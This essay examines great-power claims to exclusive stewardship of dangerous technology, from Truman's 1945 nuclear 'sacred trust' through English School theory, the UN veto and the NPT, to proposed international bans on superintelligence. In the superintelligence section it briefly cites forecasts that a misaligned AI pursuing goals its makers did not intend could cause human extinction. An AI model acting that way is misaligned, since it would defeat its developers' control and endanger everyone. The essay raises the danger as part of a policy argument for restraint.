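# Great power special responsibilities and the claim to exclusive stewardship of dangerous technology, from nuclear weapons to superintelligence

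## What does it mean to claim stewardship of a dangerous technology?

A stewardship claim is the argument that a state or company has an exclusive right to hold or control a dangerous technology because it can keep that technology safe. Governments have made this argument mostly about nuclear weapons, but it is now relevant to superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The United States and China are the most likely to claim stewardship of it. On 9 August 1945, three days after the destruction of Hiroshima, President Truman said in his *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference* that the atomic bomb was "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world" (Truman, 1945). "We must constitute ourselves trustees of this new force," he said, to prevent its misuse and turn it to the service of mankind.

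It is not quite clear whom Truman meant by "we". A few sentences earlier, he had named Britain, Canada and the United States as the countries that knew how to make the bomb and said they would keep the secret until someone found a way to control the bomb. He had then turned to Congress and to American plans, so the trustees might have been three governments or one. The ambiguity had gone by 27 October, when Truman called American possession of the bomb "a sacred trust" in a Navy Day speech in New York that Time magazine quoted at length. He promised that the United States would not violate that trust and hoped that states would one day outlaw atomic weapons for good.

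In law, a trustee holds property for somebody else's benefit and answers to a court for how he treats it. Truman borrowed the word, but most of the legal safeguards were missing. Nobody outside the three governments had appointed the trustees, and mankind, the beneficiary, had no means of dismissing them. In the same broadcast, Truman promised to go on using the bomb until Japan could no longer make war, so the thing held in trust was also a national weapon. Truman may well have been sincere, but in 1945 other countries had only his promise to behave well, not an obligation they could enforce. As Time remarked in a separate comment on the speech, the Russians "would have to trust the peace-loving U.S."

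### The argument in four steps

Without the religious language, the claim runs like this:

1. The technology is dangerous to everyone, including people whose states do not have it.
2. Only some states can hold it safely.
3. Those states therefore have a duty to hold it.
4. That duty gives them a right to keep others from having it.

All four claims appear in Truman's two speeches, though not in this order. He said that the bomb was too dangerous to let loose, that the world had seen American conduct in two great wars and knew that America loved peace, that an "awful responsibility" had come to the country, and that the secret would stay secret. These claims are separate, although they sound like a single thought when spoken aloud, and evidence for one does little to support the next.

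The claim that the technology endangers everyone is a claim of fact, and for the bomb the evidence was already strong. On 15 November 1945, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, said in a joint declaration that there could be "no adequate military defense" against the new weapons (Truman, 1945, *The President's News Conference Following the Signing of a Joint Declaration*). For superintelligence, the evidence has to come from forecasts, since no developer has built it yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists three dangers: a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) could cause human extinction, the technology could destabilise relations between states, and malicious people could misuse it.

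The case for exclusive stewardship depends a good deal on the kind of danger. If the danger is misuse, it makes sense to ask who can be trusted with the technology. But if nobody knows how to control the system, a well-meaning holder is in the same position as a malicious one, and the case fails until some developer can show that it has the control the others lack. The danger of a weapon is also as good a reason to abolish it as to leave it with its present owner.

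The claim that only some states can hold the technology safely implies that those states have both the technical competence to prevent accidents and theft and the political restraint not to use the technology to bully everyone else. A state can easily have the competence without the restraint. The holder must also be safe enough, which is a stricter standard than being safer than its rivals. Truman's evidence on all this was thin, consisting of an American president's praise of American character. Truman also said that the United States had won the race of discovery against Germany, but that showed only that it was faster. Being first is easy to confuse with being safe because the first state to develop a technology is, at that point, the only one that can be its steward.

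A trustworthy government may also be succeeded by one that is not, and the successor inherits the weapons. The number of states capable of having them can change too. In the November declaration, the three leaders conceded that "no single nation can in fact have a monopoly" on the new means of destruction. A claim to stewardship based on which states can hold the technology today therefore needs new justification each time another state becomes capable.

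A duty to hold a dangerous technology needs a moral principle behind it, something like "those who can prevent a terrible harm ought to do so". Many people accept some version of this. *Special Responsibilities* (2012), a study of American power by Mlada Bukovansky and five co-authors, defends one in which, as quoted in Stephen Walt's 2013 review, responsibilities should go to the actors best able to help those most vulnerable to a global risk. But such a principle supports a duty to reduce the danger, which a state could do by holding the technology, destroying what it has, or handing it to an international body. To establish a duty to hold it, the claimant must show that the alternatives are worse, usually because a rival would build the technology anyway and then face no counterweight. Truman gave roughly this reason for making the bomb, saying that America's enemies were searching for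 it too. The reason is respectable, but it rests on a prediction about what other people will do, which can be wrong.

A right to exclude others from a technology does not follow even if the technology is dangerous, only a few can hold it safely, and those few have a duty to hold it. Suppose only one household in a village has a sound cellar for storing dynamite. The neighbours might be wise to keep theirs in it, and the household should certainly keep the door locked. But having the cellar does not give the household the authority to search the other houses or forbid their owners to dig cellars.

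A duty to guard something includes permission to do what guarding requires, and that may be enough to justify refusing to share a secret. A right to exclude others goes further, because it places a duty on everybody else not to make the thing themselves. To justify that duty, a claimant has to establish several things that the first three steps do not. It has to show that exclusion is necessary and would work, and that the excluded states can reasonably bear the burden, which may include living without a weapon their enemies possess. It also has to explain where its authority over those states comes from.

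The best reply is that an emergency can justify acting without consent. Someone who sees a man about to strike a match in a gunpowder store may grab his arm without asking anyone else first, and if the danger is the destruction of everything, waiting for other states to consent looks reckless. I think most people would accept this reply, within limits.

But an emergency excuses only what it requires, and only while it lasts. Truman's broadcast set such a limit, since the three countries would withhold the secret only until someone found a means of control. A right that has no end date or condition for ending needs a different justification.

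### Whose acceptance counts

That foundation has to be compatible with the neighbours' formal equality with the custodian. Theorists of the English School of international relations hold that states form an international society, in which they recognise one another and accept some common rules without a world government. One of those rules is sovereign equality, which in Walt's summary means that all legitimate governments supposedly have certain rights, privileges and obligations, however weak or strong they are. Under this principle, neither Luxembourg nor the United States may give the other orders, despite the enormous difference in what they can do.

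States that claim stewardship of a dangerous technology are asking for an exception, and they are usually great powers. "Great power" ordinarily means a very strong state, but the English School theorist Hedley Bull also required that others recognise the state as having special rights and duties. By his definition, strength alone does not determine what a state may claim.

Stewardship also requires legitimacy, which means that the people and states affected by an arrangement accept it as rightful and do not obey only out of fear or self-interest. Legitimacy is hard to observe. A government that goes without nuclear weapons may believe in the rule, fear punishment, or never have wanted the weapons, and these look the same from outside. The custodian's own statements are also a poor guide. Walt notes that leaders sometimes invoke special responsibilities to rally voters behind a costly foreign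 action, and sometimes to excuse their country from rules that weaker states must follow. In 1945 Time suspected that smaller nations saw little difference between the two giants, each of which trusted its own defences more than collective action. This was an American magazine's guess at foreign opinion, so it is weak evidence, but it shows how a "sacred trust" might look to those who had not been consulted.

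### Three different rights

A state's claim that it should be in charge of a dangerous technology can mean several things, and a state that has made a good case for one of them often talks as if it had made the case for all of them.

The most modest claim is that a state has a right to possess the technology, and that others have no grounds for complaint. Everyone else could have the technology too. A right to deny requires other states not to acquire it, and they may also have to accept inspection or punishment if they try. A right to set the rules is broader still. Whoever holds it decides which uses count as peaceful, who qualifies as a safe holder, what inspectors may see, and when any of these rules change, including the rules that apply to itself.

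These do not always go together in practice. An international body could set the rules and own nothing, and a state could possess a weapon without trying to stop its neighbours from getting one. In the November declaration, Truman, Attlee and King kept the bomb's industrial secrets to themselves for the time being, which amounts to possession and denial. But they proposed that a United Nations commission work out the rules.

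Some states today possess nuclear weapons without a recognised right to them. *World nuclear forces*, a 2026 survey from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists nine nuclear-armed states. Five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, have their weapons recognised under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which other members forswear the bomb in return for promises on disarmament and civil nuclear energy. The other four are outside the treaty and lack that recognition. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal. DW notes that Israel has not officially confirmed its arsenal.

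### An exclusive right to build, or a duty to stop everyone

Someone who thinks a technology is too dangerous to spread may want one of two rules. The first allows only the custodians to build it. The second bans everyone from building it and gives the strongest states a duty to enforce the ban on themselves as well as on others. Both rules restrict the same outsiders, and politicians can defend both in the same solemn language, so they are best told apart by what the claimant gives up.

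Within three weeks, Truman endorsed both exclusive and shared stewardship. On 27 October he called American possession of the bomb a "sacred trust", with abolition as a hope. Nineteen days later the three leaders declared that responsibility rested "not on our nations alone, but upon the whole civilized world", and asked for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments, including their own. The work was to proceed in stages, each building confidence for the next, and the holders would release detailed industrial information only once effective safeguards existed. Until the stages were complete, the existing holder would keep its weapons and other states would go without, so if progress was slow, the shared duty could look to outsiders like an exclusive right.

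A rule against building superintelligence is simpler to state because there is nothing yet to dismantle. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) describes the technology as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its signatories call for a prohibition, with no exception for any country or company, until there is broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". They do not specify which public must agree, which is most of what countries would have to settle between themselves.

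Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a similar agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, ban research that advances toward superintelligence, and verify compliance, because its members would not trust one another. People could keep using current, safe AI applications. The two leading states could not build what they forbid to others, so they would not have the kind of exclusive right that Truman's October speech implied. They would still be privileged, since leading the coalition would give them a large say over its rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They also intend the halt to last only until development can proceed without the dangers they list, and whoever decides when that is will hold much of the power a steward would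 have had.

American official language now makes such proposals harder to discuss. President Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order gives the new name the old statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-set objectives. That definition includes spam filters, so a federal agency that announces it is advancing Super Intelligence may not be claiming custody of anything that exceeds human ability. A ban on superintelligence in the ordinary sense would not cover most of what the agency means by the term.

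## How do English School writers justify great power management?

A state's duty to keep a dangerous technology safe does not by itself give it authority over other states. English School writers have the most developed account of where such authority might come from. They describe great power management, in which the strongest states run international order with the acceptance of the rest. Most of these writers were thinking about war and peace in general, not any particular weapon.

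In 1939 the British scholar Alfred Zimmern hoped that moral responsibility would one day transform power so thoroughly that "Great Responsibles" would replace the Great Powers. Loke, in *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility*, calls the passage perhaps one of the first references to the idea. Bull (1977), in *The Anarchical Society*, was much less hopeful, and later writers argue with his version.

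Bull used "order" to mean a pattern of conduct that sustains the basic goals of the society of states, including the survival of that society, the independence of its members, and peace, in roughly descending priority. This ranking can harm small states, because their independence comes second to the society's survival. European powers sometimes kept the balance among themselves by dividing up a weaker neighbour, as Austria, Prussia and Russia did with Poland in the eighteenth century. Bull could therefore argue that great powers serve order without claiming that they are fair.

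### What makes a power great

Bull's definition of a great power has three parts. There must be at least two powers of comparable standing, since he thought of the great powers as a club with a rule of membership. Each must be in the front rank of military strength. Finally, other states must recognize that it has special rights and duties, and its own leaders and people must believe that it has them.

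For Bull, a great power has special rights and duties as well as strength. The main right is a say in any matter that affects the peace of the whole system, including quarrels to which the great power is not a party. The main duty is to adjust its own policies to its responsibility for that peace. Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany were as strong as any other state, but Bull denied that they were great powers in the proper sense, because nobody regarded them as holding these rights and duties.

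Defining great powers by the recognition of their special rights would be circular as a justification for those rights. A state would have special rights because others recognise it as a great power, and it would be a great power because others recognise its rights. The definition can still pick out the right states, but it leaves open why anyone should grant the recognition. Bull's answer was that the other states get order in return.

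### How inequality could serve order

Bull found it hard to see how states would ever settle a dispute if they were all equally strong and could resist any demand with equal determination, since none would have to give way. He thought gross inequality makes this simpler because the strong can, in practice, ignore the demands of the weak and bargain with only a few other states.

This argument is attractive because it works even if the great powers are entirely selfish. But it only addresses how easily disputes end. Weaker states may still object to being dominated by a few powers, even if that dominance reduces conflict.

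Bull therefore added that great powers can promote order deliberately, "by pursuing policies that work for it rather than against it", in a passage Loke quotes. Some of these policies concern their dealings with one another. They can preserve the general balance of power, so that none of them can dictate to the rest. They can avoid crises or bring them under control, as Kennedy and Khrushchev eventually did over Cuba in 1962. They can also limit wars, for example by restraining an ally whose victory would draw in the other side.

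The remaining policies use the great powers' preponderance over everyone else. A great power can keep order in its own neighbourhood, and Bull graded this kind of control by how much force it takes:

- **Dominance** means habitual force and little regard for the neighbours' sovereignty. His example was the United States in Central America and the Caribbean in the early twentieth century.
- **Hegemony** means that the great power prefers other methods and uses force reluctantly, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.
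- **Primacy** needs no force, because the others accept the leader willingly. The American position in NATO was roughly like this.

Great powers can also agree to respect each other's spheres of influence, areas where one of them has the most say. Bull distinguished between accepting as a fact that another power controls an area and accepting that it has a right to. The United States did not send troops to stop Soviet tanks in Budapest or Prague, but it did not concede that the Soviet Union was entitled to send them. A state that tolerates someone else's monopoly on a weapon may likewise be accepting that the monopoly exists without accepting that its holder has a right to it.

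Lastly, the great powers can direct affairs jointly. In his chapter on the great powers, Bull includes both a concert, in which they consult regularly and act together when they can agree, and a condominium, which is closer to joint government. He cites *On the Prevention of War* (1962) by John Strachey, a British politician who hoped that the United States and the Soviet Union would together keep the peace in a nuclear world.

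Bull warned that he was describing roles that great powers "can, and sometimes do, play", not what they actually do. Three years later he published an essay on the two superpowers titled "The Great Irresponsibles?".

### Keeping the others' consent

Bull thinks great powers can manage international order only if enough other states accept them in that role. Loke calls the relationship largely transactional. Great powers get privileges in exchange for managing order, and other states may contest those privileges if the great powers manage it poorly.

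Bull advised great powers on how to keep other states' acceptance of their role. They should not spell out the full extent of their special position, because other states are attached to the principle of equality, and openly stating the hierarchy would cause enough resentment to undermine it. They should also avoid conspicuously disorderly acts. They have to satisfy some of the demands for just change, which in the 1970s came largely from poor and formerly colonised countries. Where a region has strong secondary powers, the great powers should include them in managing it.

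Bull's advice that great powers be discreet is hard to reconcile with consent. If they understate their privileges, other states have consented to less than the great powers actually have. Bull might have replied that he was recommending tact, since every foreign ministry knows who the great powers are, and a government can tolerate an inequality that it could never formally endorse. That is plausible for something as visible as a large army, but much less so for privileges that outsiders cannot easily see.

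There is also some doubt about whose consent Bull had in mind. In *Great Power Management*, Astrov (2016) objects that in practice only the great powers' consent counts, which reduces the theory to the balance of power or to realism, the view that states act on power and interest. Great powers do need each other's agreement, but if no other agreement counts, other states are living under an arrangement between strong states, and talk of special *rights* adds nothing.

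### The hierarchy in writing

Bull's theory is easier to judge where strong states have written their privileges into a legal text, because other states then had to accept or refuse specific terms. Gerry Simpson's *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004) calls this "legalised hegemony", in which a small group of powerful states holds constitutional privileges, lesser states recognise its superior status, and its members treat one another as rough equals. Simpson, an international lawyer, reconciles this with sovereign equality by dividing equality into parts. Two states may have the same standing before a court, for instance, while only one has much say in making the law.

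The first precedent is the Concert of Europe. In November 1815, after Napoleon's final defeat, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed by treaty to meet at fixed periods, consult on their common interests and consider measures for the peace of Europe. In 1818 France joined, and the five powers promised to discuss other states' affairs only if those states invited them to and could take part in the discussions.

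The Concert had some success by Bull's standard. When the Belgians revolted against their Dutch king in 1830, the five powers met in London and decided that Belgium should be independent and permanently neutral. The Belgians disliked the terms, and the powers replied in February 1831 that each nation has its own rights but that Europe has rights too. They did not explain who had authorised them to speak for Europe. Still, a revolt that could have set France against Prussia did not lead to a general war.

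The great powers also disagreed about what their management should cover. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to intervene against revolutions in other countries, and Britain refused to endorse it. Zala (2016) argues in *Great power management and ambiguous order in nineteenth-century international society* that great power status in this supposed golden age was more fluid than writers usually think. At the Congress of Vienna, a committee had proposed sorting states into three classes to decide the precedence of their diplomats. The delegates could not agree on which states belonged in which class, so they ranked ambassadors by how long each had been at his post.

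A later attempt, at the Hague Peace Conference of 1907, failed completely. The larger states backed a plan for an international court on which eight powers would always have a judge and the others would take turns. Ruy Barbosa of Brazil led the opposition, arguing that states are equal, and the conference ended without agreement on how to choose the judges.

### San Francisco, 1945

The United Nations Charter states the hierarchy among states more plainly than any earlier text. Article 2 bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members. Article 24 gives the Security Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security, and Article 27 lets any of the five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) veto any Council decision except on procedure. *Great Powers in World Politics* traces the dispute over this veto to an unresolved tension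 between the equality of sovereign states and the belief that order needed a few dominant powers with special privileges.

H. V. Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, led a group of states that wanted to limit the veto. He accepted it for enforcement, since nobody expected a great power to go to war because it had lost a vote. His amendment would have removed the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes, so that one permanent member could not stop the Security Council from looking into a quarrel or recommending mediation.

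The four governments sponsoring the conference answered on 7 June, with French support. They said the permanent members, given their "primary responsibilities", could not be expected to accept a duty to act on a decision they had not agreed to. They also wanted the veto to cover peaceful settlement, because even an investigation might start a chain of events that ended in enforcement. They added that nobody should assume the permanent members would use the veto wilfully to obstruct the Council.

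The duty to act is a fair reason for a veto over military action. The chain-of-events argument is much weaker, because the permanent members could still have used their veto when the chain reached enforcement. What the wider veto really gave them was the power to keep a dispute from getting that far, including a dispute of their own making. (The Charter does require a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, though that does not cover a great power protecting an ally.)

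The amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The five governments that would hold the veto all voted against it, but only 15 of the other 40 states that took part joined them. The rest supported it or abstained. The committee then approved the whole voting formula by 30 votes to 2, again with 15 abstentions, and on 26 June all fifty delegations signed the Charter.

The smaller states signed the UN Charter because the alternative was probably no organisation. Tom Connally, an American senator and delegate, recalled in his memoirs telling them that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy in front of them. The delegates had reason to believe him. The United States had never joined the League of Nations, and by 1940 Germany, Japan, Italy and the Soviet Union were all outside it.

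In return for the smaller states' signatures, Evatt and his allies won a broad right of discussion for the General Assembly, where every member has one vote. The smaller states bargained under pressure, and many of those who accepted the veto plainly thought it wrong, so the agreement falls short of full legitimacy. But they did more than submit, since they argued over the text and changed parts of it, and their governments then ratified the result.

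The San Francisco conference of 1945 fits poorly with Bull's advice that great powers be discreet about their status, since the victors wrote their privilege into the UN Charter and the other states signed it. It helped that the victors confined the privilege to the Security Council and presented it as given in return for taking on a responsibility. It probably helped more that they had just won a world war. The 1815 settlement also followed a general war, while the failure at The Hague came in peacetime. These are very few cases, but they suggest that whether states accept a written hierarchy depends less on the quality of the argument for it than on the state of the world when someone proposes it.

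### New tasks and disputed rights

People now expect great powers to do more than keep the peace. In *Great power management in international society*, Shunji Cui and Barry Buzan (2016) trace the practice from the eighteenth century onward and find that its functions and meaning have changed with the distribution of power and prevailing ideas. They treat it as a "primary institution", an English School term for a deep-rooted practice, such as diplomacy, that needs no headquarters or charter. Its tasks have spread from military security to non-traditional security, which usually covers dangers such as climate change and epidemic disease.

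Newer dangers such as epidemics affect the justification for great power management as well as the workload. Military strength is an obvious qualification for stopping a war but a poor one for stopping an epidemic, where a small country with good laboratories may have more to offer. Great powers that want to manage these dangers need to show some competence besides military strength.

Great powers also need to be able to carry out a coherent policy. Drawing on many interviews about American policy toward China, Meijer and Jensen (2017) argue in *The strategist's dilemma* that the growing volume, speed and variety of dealings between societies fragment strategy-making. This makes it harder for a government to balance competition and cooperation with a rival, which is most of what Bull wanted great powers to do.

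Writers have paid less attention to the special rights that are supposed to go with the responsibilities. In *Interpreting great power rights in international society*, Zala (2020) examines the debate over whether China has a right to a sphere of influence in East Asia. He argues that if other states reject that right while still treating China as a great power, China will be a great power without historical precedent. Other states could then no longer infer special rights from a country's rank, and would have to justify each one separately.

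### The realist objection

Realists have a simpler explanation, which is that strong states do what suits them and call it responsibility. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of modern realism, agreed that "those of greatest capability take on special responsibilities", but he explained this by self-interest. The states with the most to lose from disorder will spend the most on preventing it, and the system they preserve favours them. On this view, the sponsors of the Charter wanted a veto because it was useful to them, and their statement about primary responsibilities served to justify it.

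English School writers concede much of this. In his foreword to the 2002 edition of *The Anarchical Society*, Andrew Hurrell notes that Bull valued realism for unmasking those who claim to speak for the whole of international society. Self-interest and responsibility can also coincide, as when a shipowner maintains a lighthouse to protect his own cargo and thereby keeps other people's ships off the rocks.

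English School writers reply that talk of responsibility has effects whatever the speaker's motives. Bull argued that a state which alleges a just cause for war, even insincerely, threatens order less than one which offers no reason at all, because it acknowledges that it owes other states an explanation in terms of common rules. The reason it gives also provides them with a standard to hold it to. For example, a government that claims a veto because of its responsibility for peace can hardly deny that responsibility when others complain about its conduct.

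The history of the veto supports this only weakly. The assurance of 1945 did not prevent dozens of Soviet vetoes in the Council's first decade, and the Cold War left the Council largely paralysed, as *UN Security Council Maintaining Peace during a Global Power Shift* recounts. But other states never dropped the idea that permanent members must account for their vetoes. In April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly decided to hold a debate within ten working days of any future veto. The Assembly cannot overturn the veto, and the state that cast it does not have to attend. Permanent members have kept casting vetoes since, so the obligation to explain has discouraged them only slightly.

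## What turns superior power into a special responsibility?

Bull treated special rights and duties as part of being a great power, so a state that had them for one question of international order had them for all. *Special Responsibilities*, by Bukovansky and her co-authors, ties them to particular problems. On that view, the United States might have a large recognised role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and a much smaller one in regulating banks, although its army and economy are the same in both cases.

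The book defines special responsibilities as "a differentiated set of obligations". Spilman, Cervasio and colleagues (2024) quote that definition in *The Nuclear Responsibilities Primer* and contrast special responsibilities with shared ones, which fall on every party to a treaty or every member of international society.

Special responsibilities give some states more duties, or different ones, while all states remain formally equal. States need this arrangement when they can neither share duties equally nor leave everything to the strong. If every state had the same duties on climate change, in line with sovereign equality, Fiji would owe as much as the United States, which would be unfair and would barely affect the climate. Strong states usually can't solve the problem alone either, since a rich country can cut its own emissions but not India's.

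According to *A practice in search of a theory*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book, governments were turning superior power into special responsibility long before anyone had a theory of it. When a theory emerged, it mostly attached responsibility to an existing group, the great powers. Later thinking was more flexible about who counts as special and for what purpose.

No authority above states assigns special responsibilities, so governments argue about them. *Introduction* (2012) begins with an example from November 2009, when President Obama, alongside President Hu Jintao in Beijing, welcomed a Chinese role in which "a growing economy is joined by growing responsibilities". Obama was telling China that its new wealth brought duties, and China could accept them, refuse them, or ask for something in return.

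Once others recognise a responsibility, it changes what a state can do. A government with a recognised role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons can call for inspections and organise sanctions, and many other governments will regard this as its job. The same demands from an equally strong state without that role would look like bullying. On this view, power is social and depends partly on acceptance.

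Bull had advised great powers to keep quiet about their special position, but in *Conclusion* (2012), Bukovansky and colleagues give an example of a government doing the opposite. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, told the NATO allies that it would be a grave mistake for the United States to withdraw from its global responsibilities, and he asked them to take on a larger share. He could hardly have asked for their help without acknowledging those responsibilities.

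### One superpower, three problems

Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues (2012) argue in *Nuclear proliferation* that strength alone did not give the nuclear powers special responsibilities, because the NPT's division of states into two legal categories needed the consent of those that gave up the bomb. They concede that the nuclear case should suit realists best, since the weapons are themselves the capability that sets some states apart. But their "cardinal claim" is that powerful states cannot create special responsibilities just by asserting them, because the states they address must also recognise them.

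Those other states have since used the idea for their own purposes. Spilman and colleagues collected governments' public statements at NPT meetings between 2000 and 2023 and found that members typically assign special responsibilities to three groups: Russia and the United States, all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and allies protected by another state's nuclear weapons. In 2022, for example, the European Union said that the two states with the largest arsenals had a special responsibility for disarmament. Critics use the phrase to ask when a nuclear-armed government will give up its weapons, even though that government may use it to explain why it can be trusted with them.

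In climate talks, special responsibility has mostly meant a duty to do more than other states. The 1992 United Nations climate convention says that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities", and that developed countries should take the lead. Everyone has to contribute, but rich countries should do more because they produced most of the early emissions and can best afford to cut them. The book's chapter *Climate change* (2012) adds that the countries most exposed to the damage are often those that did least to cause it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 accordingly set binding targets for industrialised countries and none for China or India.

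A great power with this kind of responsibility starts by restricting itself. According to an E-International Relations article, great powers should act on their climate responsibility by making ambitious emission cuts at home. Nobody proposed that this responsibility gave the United States an exclusive right to burn coal on humanity's behalf. Claussen and Diringer (2007), in *U.S. Exceptionalism and Climate Change (Part I)*, wrote that America had the greatest responsibility and the greatest capacity to lead on the climate, and added that they did not mean to imply any innate superiority.

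The contrast with nuclear weapons is imperfect. The Kyoto Protocol placed a burden on powerful states, but it took their existing position as the starting point. It set each country's target as a percentage of its past emissions, usually those of 1990, so heavy polluters got larger allowances than light ones.

They did not carry it for long, either. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound rich countries without also binding poor ones over the same period, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto. The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the language of differentiated responsibilities but let every country choose its own target. The United States has left that agreement twice. China, as Sanna Kopra describes in *China and Great Power Responsibility for Climate Change* (2019), has begun to present itself as a great power through ambitious climate policies,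 which suggests that taking on a burden can bring status to a state that wants it.

In finance, special responsibility began as a clear bargain. Under the monetary system agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944, the United States promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at 35 dollars an ounce. In return, it had the world's main currency and could pay many of its foreign bills in money it printed. President Nixon ended the exchange in August 1971 without consulting his allies. The dollar remained the main currency anyway, so the United States kept much of the privilege without the duty to supply gold.

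Since then it has become unclear whether any single actor is responsible for managing global finance. Walt, whose review summarises the book's finance chapter, attributes this partly to America's reduced economic weight and partly to the growing role of markets, private firms and informal networks. A special responsibility therefore needs a holder who has enough control over the problem to be blamed when things go wrong.

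### Walt's doubts

Walt, a realist, thinks the three cases support realism more than the authors admit. The United States and Russia did cut their enormous nuclear arsenals, but perhaps to save money and steady their relations, and both went on modernising the weapons they kept. On climate, short-term self-interest seems to have outweighed any wider sense of duty. Walt agrees that capability is not the only thing that gives a state a special role, but it still largely determines which states can even consider one.

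This is a fair objection to the book's evidence, because a state that does its duty when this takes little sacrifice looks just like a state pursuing its interests. To tell the two apart, we would want cases where a government made serious sacrifices for a responsibility it could have quietly dropped. The book has stronger evidence about the other states. Self-interest may explain why Washington wanted a special role, but it does not so easily explain why governments that could not change American policy by force have cared so much about the details of that role and the right to criticise it.

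Walt calls the book's ethics powerful but says that great powers seldom follow them, because leaders are rewarded for looking after their own citizens. The ethics may still be correct even if no state lives up to them, but a state's moral duty to restrain itself is poor evidence that it will. Walt also points out that the book has no "if–then" hypotheses, so it cannot be used to work out what would make the management of a shared problem more effective. This is probably his most damaging criticism for anyone who wants to use the book to judge a new claim.

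### What could justify exclusive possession

In *The ethics of special responsibilities* (2012), Bukovansky and colleagues ask which claims to special responsibility are justified. They expect the answer to differ for weapons, climate and finance, but look for general principles first and then apply them to each. The book and the wider literature offer four main grounds: a state has the capacity to help, it caused the problem, others are vulnerable, or states have agreed on its role. All four can support a duty, but it is much harder to use them to justify exclusive possession of a dangerous technology.

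In Beijing, Obama based special responsibility on capacity. If a state can do a great deal about a danger without undue sacrifice, it has a reason to do so. But this reason applies to every capable state, so as more states become capable, more of them should share the work. It would be strange to infer from "we must help because we can" that nobody else may become able to help. Someone could reply that any state able to hold a nuclear weapon safely is also able to use it, so more capable states means more danger. That may well be true, but then the reason to keep other states from becoming capable is the danger of spread, not capacity.

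Having caused the problem is an even weaker reason for a monopoly. In Prague in 2009, Obama said that the United States had a moral responsibility to act because it was the only power to have used a nuclear weapon. Considine and Souter (2021) report in *State Responsibilities and International Nuclear Politics* that he meant a responsibility to work towards disarmament. Causing harm normally creates a duty to repair it, and a factory that has poisoned a river does not gain the sole right to use it. At most, the maker of something dangerous might be justified in keeping it for a while because they know best how to dismantle it.

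*Special Responsibilities* defends an ethical principle that gives great weight to vulnerability. Vulnerability gives outsiders a strong claim on a custodian, but it does not obviously give the custodian authority over them, because an exclusive holder creates some of their dependence. A state that forbids its neighbour to build a defence cannot justify the prohibition by the neighbour's reliance on its protection. Vulnerability can justify stopping the spread of a weapon where spread would leave weak states worse off, though a ban that included the custodian might protect them even better.

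Of the four grounds, only an agreed role can directly support exclusivity, because states can consent to a duty to forgo the technology, as most did under the NPT. But the agreement binds only the states that joined, on the terms they accepted. India never joined the NPT, so it made no such promise. A custodian that breaks its own commitments also weakens its claim to hold the other parties to theirs.

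An agreement can also divide duties among states without giving any of them a monopoly over decisions. The political scientist Scott Sagan proposed in 2009 that states with and without nuclear weapons should share the work of disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states would reaffirm that their own facilities would eventually come under international inspection, and perhaps open a few of them in the meantime. States without the weapons would accept tighter limits on plants that make nuclear fuel, and all states would help pay for inspection. Considine and Souter like the breadth of this idea but doubt that it is politically workable, because states that already think the nuclear powers have failed to keep their basic promises would have to take on more duties.

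### Responsible to whom, and for what?

States can agree that a great power has responsibilities while disagreeing about what they are. Loke therefore breaks the idea into four questions: by whom, to whom, for what, and why. Each can be answered with what the state claims for itself or what others assign to it. Truman's "sacred trust", for example, was his own description of the American role, not one that other states had assigned.

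Loke applied the questions to China in two periods. During the Second World War, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government was fighting both Japan and Chinese communists, and China was hardly a great power in material strength. President Roosevelt nonetheless wanted it to be one of four "policemen" keeping the peace after the war, partly to check Japan and balance the Soviet Union. Churchill called it "quite untrue" that China was a world power equal to Britain, America or Russia. Chiang gladly accepted the role. He wrote that China wished to be strong out of duty, "not from a desire to acquire privileges and material gains", and told his public that China's responsibility extended to the whole world.

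China's ideas about great power responsibility were in some ways more demanding than those of its sponsors. For the talks at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, where the main Allies drafted a plan for the United Nations, the Chinese prepared proposals on racial equality, justice and international law. They also worried that the Soviet Union wanted to require unanimity even when a permanent member was a party to the dispute. But Chiang and his diplomat Wellington Koo did not press very hard, because they did not want to endanger China's new status. Loke sees real Chinese agency here, which seems right. The episode also shows that a state may be unable to use its rank if it depends on a sponsor to keep it.

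China's communist government, which took power in 1949, also claimed special responsibilities, but to the poor and formerly colonised countries. Under Mao, it saw its task as supporting revolution against the existing order. The United States, which had done much to make China a great power, spent two decades keeping this government out of China's seat at the United Nations. Washington thought its own responsibility was to contain communism, so each government could sincerely accuse the other of irresponsibility.

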